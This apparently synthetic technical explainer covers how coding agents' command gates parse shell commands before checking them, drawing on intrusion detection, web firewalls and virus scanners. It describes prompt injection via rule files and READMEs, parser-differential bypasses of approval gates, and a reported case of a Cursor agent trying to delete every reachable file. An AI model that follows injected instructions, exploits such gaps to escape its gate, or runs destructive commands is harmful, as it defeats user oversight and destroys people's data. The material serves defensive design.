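# Parsing AI agents' commands into a standard form before checking them against policy

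## How agents run commands and how a gate checks them

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools and lets the model choose which tool to use next. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have a tool for running shell commands, the lines of text that a programmer types into a terminal to search files, run tests or install software. These products usually check each command before it runs. The component that checks them is a command gate, and the rules it applies are its policy.

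Shell commands are harder to check than they look because each one is a short program, and the shell language allows many ways to write the same request. A gate that searches the text for familiar patterns can misread a command and approve something different from what the shell does. Instead, the gate can parse every command into a standard structure, called its canonical form, and apply the policy to that.

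### From tool call to running process

A language model only produces text, so the application around it has to run the commands. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the loop. The application sends the model a user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the tool and sends back the output. The model then either makes another request or finishes with an answer.

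In Anthropic's guide *Bash tool*, the main field in a shell command request is a single string named `command`. The guide's sample application keeps one Bash shell process running and writes each string to it as though someone had typed it, so a change of directory in one call still holds in the next. Agents send requests to fetch a URL or call an API in the same way, except that the arguments are in separate named fields.

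The gate acts after the application receives the command string and before the shell does. Because it is ordinary program code, it can enforce rules more reliably than instructions to the model can. Anthropic notes in its documentation of Claude Code's permissions that the program, not the model, enforces the rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits.

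A gate returns one of three verdicts. If the verdict is *allow*, the command runs at once. If it is *deny*, the command does not run. If it is *ask*, the gate escalates the command to a person, or sometimes a second model, for a decision. In Codex's policy files, these verdicts are named `allow`, `forbidden` and `prompt`, according to OpenAI's *Rules* documentation. When several rules match a command, both Codex and Claude Code apply the strictest. A Claude Code user who denies every `aws` command therefore cannot use a narrower allow rule to make an exception for `aws s3 ls`.

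For developers who build on Claude Code's engine, Anthropic documents six steps for checking a call, in this order: the developer's own scripts, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a callback to the developer's application. The deny and ask rules still apply to a call that a script has approved.

The gate also returns *ask* when it cannot interpret a command. Claude Code asks for approval whenever it cannot fully parse a command, and always for commands longer than 10,000 characters. Refusing or escalating in such cases is called failing closed. But someone has to stop and read each command, and in an unattended run there may be nobody to do it; one Claude Code mode turns every prompt into a refusal. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, an account of the company's own use of the agent, describes a policy that allows common harmless commands without approval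 so that ordinary engineering work moves quickly. These interruptions create pressure to allow more commands, and a command allowed by mistake runs without human review.

### Why the command may be harmful

Sometimes the model makes a mistake without any attacker being involved. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite users of the code editor Cursor who reported that, during normal work, its agent had tried to wipe a computer with a command that deletes every file it can reach. By the time they noticed, important data was gone.

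The other source of harmful commands is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent reads and follows them. A model takes in the user's request and a project's files together, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. Liu and colleagues tested this on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They prepared 314 malicious instructions for coding-rule files, which developers download to tell an agent about a project's conventions, and gave the agents ordinary programming tasks. The attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time, depending on the editor and model. The researchers assumed that the developer had let the agent run commands without confirmation, so these figures describe agents with hardly any gate. The models date from 2025.

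Newer models remain open to the same attack. *ParseGap* (Li, November 2026) reports small trials in which a project's README file contained the attacker's instructions. The agent Roo Code produced the attacker's intended effect in five of five attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna and one of five with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent OpenCode did so in four of four and two of four attempts, respectively. These are too few attempts to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attack can still work. Li also assumes that the attacker controls files in the project directory, including Git metadata, and not only the text that the model reads.

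A gate cannot distinguish a mistake from an injection, and it does not need to. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for agents' shell commands that receives only the command and a few facts about the file system, such as where the project directory is. It does not receive the user's prompt or the model's reasoning, so it applies the same rules whatever led to the command. But the gate must then infer almost everything from the command itself, which requires predicting how a shell will interpret it.

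### What a shell does with a line

Here is a harmless line that a coding agent might well produce:

```
grep -rn "TODO" src | sort > todo.txt
```

The command searches the directory `src` for lines that contain TODO, which programmers usually use to mark unfinished work, sorts the results and saves them in `todo.txt`. A shell turns this text into running programs through a fixed sequence of steps. The Open Group (2024) defines the sequence in POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, and GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation* summarizes it for Bash.

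1. The shell splits the characters into tokens, which are words and operators. The example has eight: `grep`, `-rn`, `"TODO"`, `src`, `|`, `sort`, `>` and `todo.txt`. The third still has its quotation marks. An unquoted operator ends a word whether or not a space comes before it.
2. It parses the tokens into simple commands, each of them one program name with its arguments, assignments and redirections. In the example the operator `|` joins two simple commands into a pipeline, which feeds the output of `grep` to `sort`.
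3. It expands each word. Variables give way to their values, `~` to the user's home directory, arithmetic to its result, and an embedded command to the output of running that command. The example has nothing to expand. Bash also performs brace expansion, which turns one word with alternatives in braces into several words, and GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions* places it ahead of all the others.
4. It splits the unquoted results of those expansions into fields, normally at spaces, tabs and newlines. One word can become several arguments, or none.
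5. It matches wildcards such as `*` against the names of existing files and puts the matching names in their place.
6. It removes the quotation marks, so that `"TODO"` becomes `TODO`.
7. It opens the redirections. In the example, `> todo.txt` normally creates the file, or empties it if it already exists. The operator and the file name do not appear among the program's arguments.
8. It finds each program and starts it with an argument vector (argv), the list of separate strings that the operating system passes to a program at its start. `grep` receives `["grep", "-rn", "TODO", "src"]` and `sort` receives `["sort"]`.

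By the last step, the file name is in neither list, so a gate that checked only programs and their arguments would miss the one lasting change the line makes.

Because of expansion, a gate that reads the text beforehand cannot always know a command's final arguments. If a word contains an embedded command, the shell has to run that command to find out what the word is, so one program can start before the arguments of another exist. The results also depend on the variables and files present at that moment. The shell does not expand the whole line in advance. Where `&&` joins two commands, it expands the second only if the first succeeds, and by then the first may have changed the files that a wildcard in the second will match.

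### Rules about text and rules about structure

Suppose a policy approves any command whose text begins with `grep`, a rule presumably meant for file searches. The example begins with `grep`, so the rule approves the whole command, including a second program and a write to a file. That is harmless here, since `sort` is useful and the user probably wants the list. But the rule would also have approved a different program after the `|` or a different file name after the `>`.

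Claude Code and Codex are both more careful than this. Claude Code splits a line at the shell's separators and requires each part to pass on its own. It checks the target of a redirection against the rules for editing files. In the example, `grep`, `sort` and `todo.txt` must each pass. Codex splits a script only when it is a plain chain of commands joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a redirection, a variable or a wildcard, Codex treats the whole script as a single argument to `bash`. A rule that allows `grep` therefore does not match the example, because the list that Codex compares with the rule begins with `bash`.

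Splitting a command helps only if the gate splits it where the shell does. Anthropic's guide to the Bash tool includes a sample check that cuts the command into words with a Python library function, requires the first word to be on an allowlist (a list of programs that may run without asking), and rejects operators that are separate words. The library function leaves an operator inside a word if there are no spaces around it, but the shell still treats it as an operator. This is called a parser differential, where two programs read the same input as different structures. Anthropic points out this gap, calls the check a tripwire for obvious mistakes, and recommends running the whole session inside a container or virtual machine as the real control.

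A canonical form removes differences in how a command is spelled. `grep -rn "TODO" src`, the same command with single quotes and the same command with no quotes all produce the same argv, so one rule about the argv covers all three. How far to take this is a design choice. `grep` treats `-r -n` and `-rn` alike, but they produce different argvs, so only a gate programmed with `grep`'s options can treat them as the same command. Claude Code strips certain wrapper commands, which are programs that run another program named in their arguments, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. But Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form in which the model usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program, which may start in some other way.

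CARE reduces commands to a standard form in a separate stage. Liu and colleagues apply a fixed series of rewrites that unwrap commands, normalize quotation marks and escapes, and decode simple obfuscation, all without running any part of the command. They aim to produce a stable form for checking rather than a full account of what the command means. Their checker also keeps the original tokens alongside the rewritten ones, so later rules can match either.

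### The parse-then-shell gate

A gate can build a good canonical form and still hand the shell the original text. Li calls this design a *parse-then-shell gate* and defines it as follows. The gate $G$ takes a command string $s$, parses it with a parser of its own and applies its rules to the result:

$$\delta_G(s) = \mathrm{rules}_G(\mathrm{parse}_G(s)) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{ask}, \text{deny}\}$$

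When the gate returns *allow*, it passes the raw string $s$ to a shell. It may also select the sandbox settings for that run, which Li writes as $\kappa_G(s)$. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on what a running process can read, write or reach. The shell parses $s$ again from the beginning, and there is no guarantee that it will produce the same structure that the gate approved. All eight coding agents that Li tested work this way.

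Li counts it as a violation when a gate allows a string that, when Bash runs it, has at least one effect the policy prohibits. A string that does nothing is not a violation, even if the gate badly misread it. There are three points at which a command's effect can differ from what the gate approved.

One step that can go wrong is the parse. If the gate's parser missed the `|` in the example, it would find one command where the shell runs two, and the gate would not apply any rule to `sort`.

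Problems can also arise from how a program interprets its own arguments. The gate may split a command into the same words as the shell, and the program may still do something that the rule's author did not expect. For example, `sort` has an option for writing its output to a file, though it looks like a program that only reads. Anthropic lists it with `find`, `sed` and `git` among the commands whose options can write files or run other programs. Li puts redirections and variable assignments in the same category, which would therefore include a gate that parsed the example correctly and then ignored `> todo.txt`. A more exact shell parser does not help in these cases, because the command has already been parsed correctly.

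If a user has started the agent in a read-only sandbox, the operating system will refuse to create `todo.txt` even when the gate has approved the command. That protection disappears if the approval also switches the sandbox off. OpenAI documents that `allow` does this in Codex, where the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since the stated purpose of the rules is to let chosen commands out of the sandbox. Li counts it as one because the user had asked for a read-only session, and a rule that seemed to permit only reading removed the limit without notice. That seems the better view, at least where a product offers both settings side by side.

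Some failures fit none of these descriptions. A gate can parse a command correctly and flag it for human review, but then let a more permissive rule override the flag. Li records these precedence errors separately, along with overly permissive default settings.

### How common the failures are

Li counted 171 distinct public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream agents: Amazon Q, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Copilot CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Mistral Vibe, Ollama and Roo Code. The other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that also runs shell commands behind a gate.

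One such advisory covers a fault in Claude Code that Liu and colleagues discuss in CARE. The program's check for read-only commands mishandled abbreviated options and the variable that tells the shell where to split fields. The shell splits fields and the called program interprets abbreviated options, so the check had to model both behaviors correctly. To exploit the fault reliably, an attacker also had to get untrusted content into the model's context (a prompt injection). In manual mode, Claude Code now asks for approval when a command sets the field-splitting variable, even if the rest of the command only reads.

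The number of advisories is a rough measure. It depends on people finding, reporting and publishing faults, so a project that attracts many researchers, or that publishes every report, will have more of them. This may explain part of OpenClaw's two-thirds share. The count also doesn't measure how many attacks took place. Still, the 58 advisories outside OpenClaw are spread over products from several companies, so it is hard to blame the problem on one team's carelessness.

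## Where to put the parser: what network filters, web firewalls and virus scanners showed

The parse-then-shell gate repeats an older design in which one program checks input that another will later interpret. Network monitors, web firewalls and virus scanners all work this way, and attackers have got past all of them with inputs that the two programs parse differently.

There are three ways to arrange such a check. The simplest is to *inspect a copy*. The checker parses a copy of the input, while the original goes on to its destination, where another program parses it again. The second is to *rewrite and forward*. The checker parses the input, rewrites it in one standard form and sends on only that version, which should leave little room for the next parser to interpret it differently. The third is to *parse once*, so that the program that does the work acts on the same parsed structure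 that the checker checks. All eight coding agents that Li tested inspect a copy.

### Network monitors that read a copy of the traffic

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when it detects an attack. Most commercial ones in the 1990s were passive. They copied packets off the wire, pieced together the data they carried and searched it for strings typical of known attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that such a system often cannot predict what the receiving computer will do with a packet, because the packet does not contain enough information.

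"Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service: Eluding Network Intrusion Detection" described two ways to make a network monitor misread traffic. An *insertion* attack works when the monitor is more lenient than the receiving computer. The attacker sends a packet that the monitor accepts and the computer discards, so the monitor's version of the data contains extra characters that break up the string it is searching for. An *evasion* attack works when the monitor is stricter. It discards a packet that the computer accepts, and so misses part of the data. Making the monitor's parser stricter can therefore prevent insertion but allow evasion, so the monitor has to interpret packets exactly as the computer behind it does.

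But computers differ in how they reassemble a packet that the sender has split into fragments, as the Internet Protocol allows. When two fragments overlapped and carried different data, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 kept the data that arrived first, while Linux and several other systems let newer data overwrite it in some overlaps. No single rule is correct for a monitor that protects both kinds of machine. Ptacek and Newsham call a case like this ambiguous because the monitor needs a second source of information, such as the destination's operating system, to reach the right conclusion.

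The study ran up to 27 tests on each of four products. Every test sent a request that imitated a well-known attack on web servers, and only the way the packets carried it varied. All four products recognized the request in ordinary packets. A real computer received the same packets for comparison. None of the products recognized the request in any fragmentation test, even when the fragments arrived in order and did not overlap. One product, Network Flight Recorder, could reassemble fragmented packets but could not match patterns in a data stream carried by those packets. A command gate would fail in much the same way if it parsed a command correctly but then applied its rules to the raw text.

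These products are long obsolete, and vendors could add missing features such as fragment reassembly. The ambiguous cases were harder to fix. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, considered how a monitor might resolve them while still inspecting only a copy of the traffic. It could keep a database of every computer on the network, but it would also need a model of how each operating system and application behaves. It could follow every possible reading in parallel, which works if there are only a few. But an attacker who sends two conflicting versions of each of $n$ characters creates $2^n$ readings, and the monitor soon runs out of memory. The monitor also cannot treat all strange traffic as hostile, because harmless software also produces overlapping fragments and conflicting retransmissions.

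### The traffic normalizer

Handley and colleagues developed a *traffic normalizer*, which sits in the path of incoming traffic, ahead of the monitor, and removes ambiguities from packets before forwarding them. It reassembles fragments into whole packets. If a sender retransmits some data with different content, the normalizer substitutes the content it received first, so the monitor and the receiving computer get the same version. It also drops many malformed packets and clears bits that the standard requires to be zero.

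To find out what needed normalizing, the researchers went through each protocol's header field by field, asking what values a field could take, how an attacker could exploit them and what changing them would break. They found 73 normalizations, of which their program, `norm`, performed 54. They preferred to normalize a field even when they knew of no attack that used it, since doing so might stop one they had missed. They also ran `norm` on its own output to check that a second pass changed nothing. A gate should pass the same test by leaving a command unchanged if it is already in canonical form.

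The slowdown was acceptable. On a 1.1 GHz PC, `norm` processed about 101,000 packets per second from a recording of real traffic, compared with 727,000 for copying the packets without examining them. The test left out receiving and sending packets, but Handley and colleagues judged that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions.

A more awkward problem is that some rewrites break legitimate software. Every packet carries a limit on how many routers it can pass through, and the normalizer can raise a low limit to make sure the packet reaches its destination. This breaks `traceroute`, a diagnostic tool that sends packets with low limits on purpose. The researchers left such choices to each site. The normalizer also has to remember incomplete packets and open connections, so an attacker can try to exhaust its memory. Because traffic passes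 through the normalizer, it can fail closed, which a passive monitor cannot do. However, failing closed may also cut off legitimate connections.

The normalizer could not resolve one ambiguity. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet data, lets a sender mark a character as urgent. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving application may read "robot" or "root", depending on one of its settings. Both readings are legitimate, and the normalizer has no access to the setting. Rewriting can remove ambiguity in an input's form, but not ambiguity that depends on information only the receiver has.

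### Web firewalls and differing readings of a request

A web application firewall checks HTTP requests, the kind browsers send, before they reach a website's software. Unlike a passive monitor, it can block a request. But it normally forwards the requests it allows in their original form, and the web framework behind it (the library an application uses to receive requests) parses them again. As with a passive monitor, the parse that the firewall checks is therefore separate from the one the application uses.

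Older evasions disguised the text of the attack. For example, a web address can represent a character by a numeric code, which can itself be encoded. If the firewall decodes the address once and the application decodes it twice, the application ends up with text that the firewall never checked. Decoding repeatedly doesn't always solve this, because the firewall may then decode something that the application would have left encoded. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) note in *WAFFLED* that vendors have taken measures against most of the known disguises. To look for a different weakness, the researchers left the attack text intact and changed only the structure around it.

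The researchers wrote grammars for three formats in which a request can carry data: JSON, XML and the multipart format that browsers use for file uploads. A program generated requests from these grammars and mutated their headers, separators and other parts. Each request contained an attack that all the firewalls blocked in its ordinary form. The researchers sent 373,670 requests through five firewalls with default settings to applications built on popular frameworks. They counted a bypass only if the request passed the firewall and the framework then recovered the attack text. They estimate that without the second condition, more than half of the mutated requests could have counted as bypasses, although many would have been unreadable to any application. Li's count of violations follows the same principle.

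After discarding mutations that contributed nothing, Akhavani and colleagues had 1,207 bypasses: 557 for JSON, 351 for multipart and 299 for XML. These totals count each firewall-framework pair separately, and the bypasses fall into 24 classes, so there are far fewer distinct weaknesses. The paper's abstract attributes the bypasses to all five firewalls, but its detailed results list none for Amazon's. That exception is encouraging because it means careful parsing can at least avoid the faults this test could find.

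In one class of bypass, the firewall and the framework derived different markers from the same header for separating the parts of a multipart body, so the firewall examined harmless parts while the framework found the attack in another. An attacker can often choose the format as well. The researchers examined the password-reset forms of about fifty popular websites, and more than 90% accepted a multipart body in place of the usual encoding. A firewall must therefore interpret every format the application accepts, including formats the site's own pages never use.

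To fix the problem, Akhavani and colleagues built HTTP-Normalizer, which rewrites requests before forwarding them. Its strict parser, generated from the grammar in the published standards, reads a multipart body into a data structure that has no place for deprecated or optional features. The program rejects any request that does not fit this structure. Otherwise, it writes a new request entirely from the structure, so it cannot forward a malformed piece of the original.

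In a test on 63 bypasses drawn from all 12 multipart classes, the normalizer rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight. Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all eight. This is good evidence for the method, but the prototype handles only multipart bodies, and JSON and XML account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses. The evidence on false positives is weaker. The normalizer accepted a set of valid examples from three software projects' test suites, but real traffic may include clients that break the standard and still work today.

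Two servers can also disagree in this way. A request to a large website may pass through several servers, and *HTTP request smuggling* exploits differences in how they read it, typically over where one request ends and the next begins. An attacker can then hide a malicious request inside a harmless one. A command gate makes a very similar mistake when it overlooks an operator. In 2021 Jabiyev and three colleagues published T-Reqs, a tool that sends generated requests to several servers to find differences in how they read them, and WAFFLED adapted it for its experiments.

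### Virus scanners and the applications behind them

Virus scanners traditionally searched files for byte patterns taken from known viruses. Virus writers learned to compress, encrypt or rearrange their code so that the pattern disappeared but the program still did the same thing. Developers then added unpacking to scanners, which recovers the hidden code, and emulation, which runs a suspicious program in a simulated computer and records its behavior. Scanners also still use byte patterns because matching them takes little computation.

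A malicious program may detect that it is being emulated and behave harmlessly. The scanner also has to find the program within the file before running it, so a parsing mistake can defeat emulation as easily as it defeats a search for byte patterns.

Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, focused on that parsing step. They took simple viruses that scanners already recognized and altered only the information around the malicious code, such as header fields. Some alterations made the scanner misidentify the file type. Others made it parse the file's structure differently from how the application would. The researchers found 45 exploits and tested them on 36 scanners, and both kinds of alteration worked against every scanner. The products date from around 2011, so these figures do not describe current ones, but the explanation for the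 failures is less dated.

The obvious remedy is a better parser, and Jana and Shmatikov argue that it is close to impossible for a scanner that serves many computers. Suppose a format's specification $S$ defines how to read the set $I_S$ of valid files. Real applications also accept some invalid files, and each interprets them in its own way. Application $i$ therefore behaves like this:

$$P_i(x) = \begin{cases} S(x) & \text{if } x \in I_S \\ D_i(x) & \text{if } x \in I_i \\ \text{error} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

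Here $I_i$ is the set of invalid files that application $i$ accepts, and $D_i$ is its own way of reading them. A scanner that protects $n$ applications has to reproduce $D_1$ to $D_n$, bugs included, and update them whenever somebody installs a new version of an application. Rejecting all invalid files would be simpler, but Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows executables depart from their specification.

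BusyBox and GNU coreutils are an example of how hard it is to copy a parser. Both are collections of the standard Unix programs that shell commands run, with supposedly equivalent functions. After 12 years of corrections, they still differed in many cases in how they parsed files. A gate that models one collection may be wrong about a machine that has the other.

The defenses that worked best let the scanner use the application's own parsing. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, resisted two attacks on compressed gzip files because it used essentially the same decompression code as the application. Scanners that check files as the user opens them could also handle malformed archives, because the user's program had already unpacked the contents. That did not help with Word documents, which the scanner still had to parse. In one trial, ClamAV missed an infected document even though OpenOffice could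 open it.

Jana and Shmatikov also sketched, but did not build, a parse-once design. The application's parser would run with few privileges and give its results to the scanner. If the scanner approved them, the rest of the application would receive those same results. The parser needs low privileges because it handles the file before anything has checked it, and a malicious file might exploit a bug in the parser. The design needs cooperation from every application's developer, which may be the main obstacle.

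### Recognizing the whole input before acting on it

*Language-theoretic security* turns these lessons into a general method. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) advises developers to define acceptable input with a formal grammar, check the whole input against it before any other code acts, and reject anything that does not match. The paper contrasts this with *shotgun parsing*, in which a program scatters its checks through the code that processes the input. Such a program may act on part of an input before it finds a fault in the rest.

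They also want the grammar to be simple, because an algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept the same inputs if their languages are deterministic context-free. Roughly, this means that a parser can read them from left to right with a single stack and without guessing. No algorithm can do this comparison for all context-free grammars, so developers who choose a more complex format may be able to test whether two parsers agree but not prove it. Proving that two parsers accept the same inputs is still not enough for a gate, because the parsers can build different structures from those inputs.

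Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimated that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. They judged this themselves, in hindsight, so the exact share deserves little weight. Android's "Master Key" bugs are more direct evidence. One component verified the signature on an app's package and another installed the app, but they read the package differently, so an attacker could get Android to install contents that the verifier had never checked. The eventual repair included using the same parser for both jobs.

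The researchers advise against silently correcting invalid input, because an attacker can use the correction to assemble the attack. A gate can still rewrite commands into a canonical form, because this need not involve correcting them. Once it has fully parsed a command, it can safely drop quotation marks that don't change its meaning. If a closing quotation mark is missing, the gate would have to guess where it belongs, so it should refuse or escalate the command.

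### What changes when the destination is a shell

An agent's gate has one large advantage over all of these systems because the same application usually contains the gate and starts the shell. A network monitor could not control how a distant computer reassembled packets, and a mail server's scanner could not control which program opened an attachment. An agent's developer can choose the shell, its version and its settings, or can start a simple command directly from the argv that the gate approved, so the parse-once design is feasible.

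Strict parsing probably also causes fewer problems for a command gate than for a web firewall. A firewall that rejects an oddly formed request may lock a customer with old software out of the site, but when a gate rejects an oddly written command, the application can return the refusal to the model, which can try a plainer version. A gate can't make Bash a simple language, but it can limit automatic approval to a small subset of it. Codex already does this by splitting only plain chains of commands.

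On the other hand, shell commands depend much more on the state of the machine than network traffic does. Many of the ambiguities that Ptacek and Newsham listed depend on facts that change slowly, such as a computer's operating system or its place in the network. But the meaning of a shell command can depend on variables and files that the agent's previous command has just changed. A gate on the same machine can look these up, so it has the second source of information that network monitors lacked, though what it finds may be out of date by the time the command runs.

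Even the parse-once design covers only the parsing done by the shell. The program still interprets its own options after receiving its argv, and a library that fetches a URL parses the address again. For these later steps, the gate is again inspecting a copy of input that the program parses separately, so like a virus scanner it needs an accurate model of each program it allows.

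## Parsing a shell command into a structure

A gate that inspects a copy and a gate that parses once both start by turning the command's text into structured data that they can check against rules. Later checks can't catch a program or file that is missing from that data.

### From tokens to a record

The running example, `grep -rn "TODO" src | sort > todo.txt`, has eight tokens. A flat list of tokens doesn't show which words belong to which program. A parser groups them into a *syntax tree*, in which each node stands for one construct of the shell language and its branches for the parts of that construct. In simplified form, the tree for the example is:

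```
pipeline
├── simple command
│   ├── program name: grep
│   ├── argument: -rn
│   ├── argument: "TODO"
│   └── argument: src
└── simple command
    ├── program name: sort
    └── redirection
        ├── operator: >
        └── target: todo.txt
```

The redirection is a branch of `sort` because the shell's grammar attaches a redirection to the simple command it appears in. If `> todo.txt` came before the `|`, the tokens would be the same, but `grep` would write to the file and `sort` would receive no input.

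A policy doesn't need every detail of the tree. The gate can reduce it to a record with one entry for each simple command:

```json
{
  "operator": "|",
  "commands": [
    {"assignments": [],
     "argv": ["grep", "-rn", "TODO", "src"],
     "redirections": []},
    {"assignments": [],
     "argv": ["sort"],
     "redirections": [
       {"stream": "output", "mode": "overwrite", "target": "todo.txt"}]}
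  ]
}
```

With this record, one rule can approve `grep` and `sort` as programs while another decides whether the agent may overwrite `todo.txt`.

Li uses the same structure in ShellPlan, an experimental gate that accompanies the ParseGap study, and defines it with a short grammar:

$$P ::= c \;\mid\; P \mathbin{\texttt{;}} P \;\mid\; P \mathbin{\texttt{\&\&}} P \;\mid\; P \mathbin{\texttt{||}} P \;\mid\; P \mathbin{\texttt{|}} P, \qquad c ::= \langle A,\; w_0 w_1 \cdots w_n,\; R \rangle$$

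A plan $P$ is either one simple command $c$ or two smaller plans joined by one of four operators. Each simple command has a set of assignments $A$, a program name $w_0$ with its arguments, and an ordered list of redirections $R$. The program name must be literal text, so ShellPlan escalates a command whose program name comes from a variable. In the example, $R$ is empty for `grep` and contains one redirection for `sort`. ShellPlan escalates the command because of that redirection. Its read-only policy permits output redirection only to the null device, which discards anything written to it.

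Some gates use a flatter record. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, creates a `bash:` target for each simple command and a `write:` target for each file that a redirection writes to. The example would produce one target for `grep`, one for `sort` and `write:todo.txt`. This keeps rules short, but the targets omit the operators that connect the commands. A rule against piping a downloaded file straight into an interpreter needs that information. PraisonAI also checks the original command, which still contains the operators, but only as text.

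### Choosing a parser

The eight coding agents in Li's study turn shell commands into structures in several ways. Codex, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Qwen Code use tree-sitter-bash, a general-purpose Bash parser. Roo Code uses the JavaScript library shell-quote and rewrites parts of the command. Continue uses a hand-written parser, and Cline matches text patterns and checks individual tokens.

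The main choices differ in how much of the shell language they cover and in what happens when the text doesn't fit:

| Parser | What it covers | Text it cannot parse | Shell it models |
|---|---|---|---|
| shell-quote | Words, quotation marks, comments and operators, as a flat list | May raise an error, or return a list that differs from the shell's | No particular shell or version |
| bashlex | Most of Bash's grammar, as a tree; complex expansions remain text | Raises an error | Bash, as it was when the developer translated its parser |
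| tree-sitter-bash | Nearly all of Bash's grammar, as a tree | Marks an error and continues | Bash, as the maintainers describe it |
| The shell's own parser | The whole language | Reports a syntax error | The installed version, under the same settings |
| A parser for a strict subset | Only the constructs that its developers chose | Refuses the command | Whichever shell and version they test against |

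A tokenizer such as shell-quote splits a command into words and operators but doesn't group them into a structure. For the example, it returns six strings and two objects for the operators `|` and `>`. The gate's developers then have to write the rest of a shell parser to determine which words form a command and which word is a file name. OpenAI's first version of Codex, written in TypeScript, used shell-quote and asked the user whenever the library could not parse a command. When the company rewrote Codex in Rust, it switched to tree-sitter-bash to get a fuller tree.

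The Python library bashlex is a translation of Bash's own parser, so it should agree with Bash more closely than a parser written from the manual. But its developers have to update it by hand when Bash changes.

Using the shell's own parser avoids the problem of copying it, if the shell makes the parser available. Bash can check a script's syntax without running it but has no option to export the parse tree. PowerShell can export its tree. In a December 2025 change note published with OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)*, a developer reported finding no PowerShell parsing library as good as tree-sitter-bash. Codex therefore runs a small PowerShell script that parses the agent's command with PowerShell's own parser and returns the tree. The parser's settings must still match those of the shell that will run the command. In Bash, for instance, aliases and certain shell options change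 how the same text parses.

A gate also has to model the shell that will run the command. Seven of the agents Li tested start `/bin/bash` or `/bin/sh`, and Roo Code sends the command to its terminal's shell. The shell that runs can therefore differ between machines. On a Mac, `/bin/bash` is Bash 3.2, an old version, and the default terminal shell is Zsh. On Debian, `/bin/sh` is a smaller shell called dash. Codex uses one Bash grammar for scripts meant for Bash, Zsh and `sh`. This is reasonable for very simple commands, which these shells mostly parse the same way, but riskier for complicated ones.

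### Why editor parsers are risky in a gate

Tree-sitter, the system behind tree-sitter-bash, builds parsers for code editors. An editor has to highlight code while a programmer is still typing it, so the text is often incomplete. A tree-sitter parser therefore returns a tree for any input. If part of the text doesn't fit the grammar, the parser marks that part as an error or treats a symbol as missing, then parses the rest.

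If the example lacked the quotation mark after `TODO`, Bash would treat the rest of the line as an unfinished string and report an error. A parser that recovers from errors might instead insert the missing mark somewhere and produce an ordinary-looking pipeline. In an editor, a mistake like this miscolors a few words until the next keystroke.

In this case the mistake is also harmless in a gate, because Bash won't run the line. But when Bash accepts text that the parser's grammar doesn't cover, error recovery may produce a tree that lacks a command the shell will run. A gate that collects only the complete commands in the tree and ignores the parts marked as errors can then approve the line without checking that command.

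Tree-sitter reports whether a parse tree contains an error, so the gate can refuse any command whose tree has one. Developers have to add this check themselves, but tree-sitter-bash can be a sensible choice for a gate that includes it.

### Accepting only listed constructs

A tree without errors may still contain constructs that the gate's developers never considered. Gates commonly walk the tree, handle the node types their developers thought mattered, and skip the others. If a skipped node contains a command, the gate won't check that command against any rule.

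A *node allowlist* reverses this default. The developers list the node types that the gate can interpret, and the gate escalates the whole command if its tree contains any other type. A construct they forgot to list then causes an unnecessary prompt rather than an unsafe approval.

The Rust library *bash-ast 0.8.21* converts the output of tree-sitter-bash into a tree with a fixed set of types, and its documentation lists permission checks as a use. It returns an error for any unfamiliar node type, so it cannot silently drop one added in a later version of the grammar. The gate's developers must still decide which of the known types to accept.

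OpenAI's open-source code for Codex contains a compact node allowlist. As of February 2026, it processed a script in these steps:

1. Codex checks that the command consists of a shell (`bash`, `zsh` or `sh`), the option `-c` or `-lc`, and one script.
2. It parses the script with tree-sitter-bash and stops if the tree contains an error.
3. It visits every node. It accepts eleven types, which cover the program as a whole, lists, pipelines, commands and their names, words, numbers, quoted strings and their contents, and words built from several adjoining pieces.
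4. It checks the punctuation, and accepts only `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|` and the two kinds of quotation mark.
5. It puts the commands in their original order and converts each into an argv. It removes quotation marks and joins adjoining pieces, so `"/usr"'/'"local"/bin` becomes the single argument `/usr/local/bin`. It accepts a double-quoted string only if the contents are literal text.

The result is either a complete list of argvs or nothing. Without its redirection, the running example would produce `["grep", "-rn", "TODO", "src"]` and `["sort"]`. With `> todo.txt`, it produces nothing, because redirections are not on the list of accepted syntax. Tests in the same file confirm that Codex also rejects parentheses, variables, embedded commands, assignments before a command and a trailing `&&`.

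According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex then applies the user's rules to the whole `bash` call. It therefore fails closed only if the user has not allowed `bash -lc` in general, because a rule allowing it would match every script too complicated to split.

The list can grow as developers find harmless commands that it excludes. In December 2025, Codex began to accept words built from adjoining pieces, because agents often attach a quoted value directly to an option. The new tests checked that Codex still rejected such words when they contained a variable or an embedded command. A separate function from February 2026 handles a single command that takes its input from lines written in the script itself. It returns only the command's words rather than the full record, but those are enough for a rule about the program's name.

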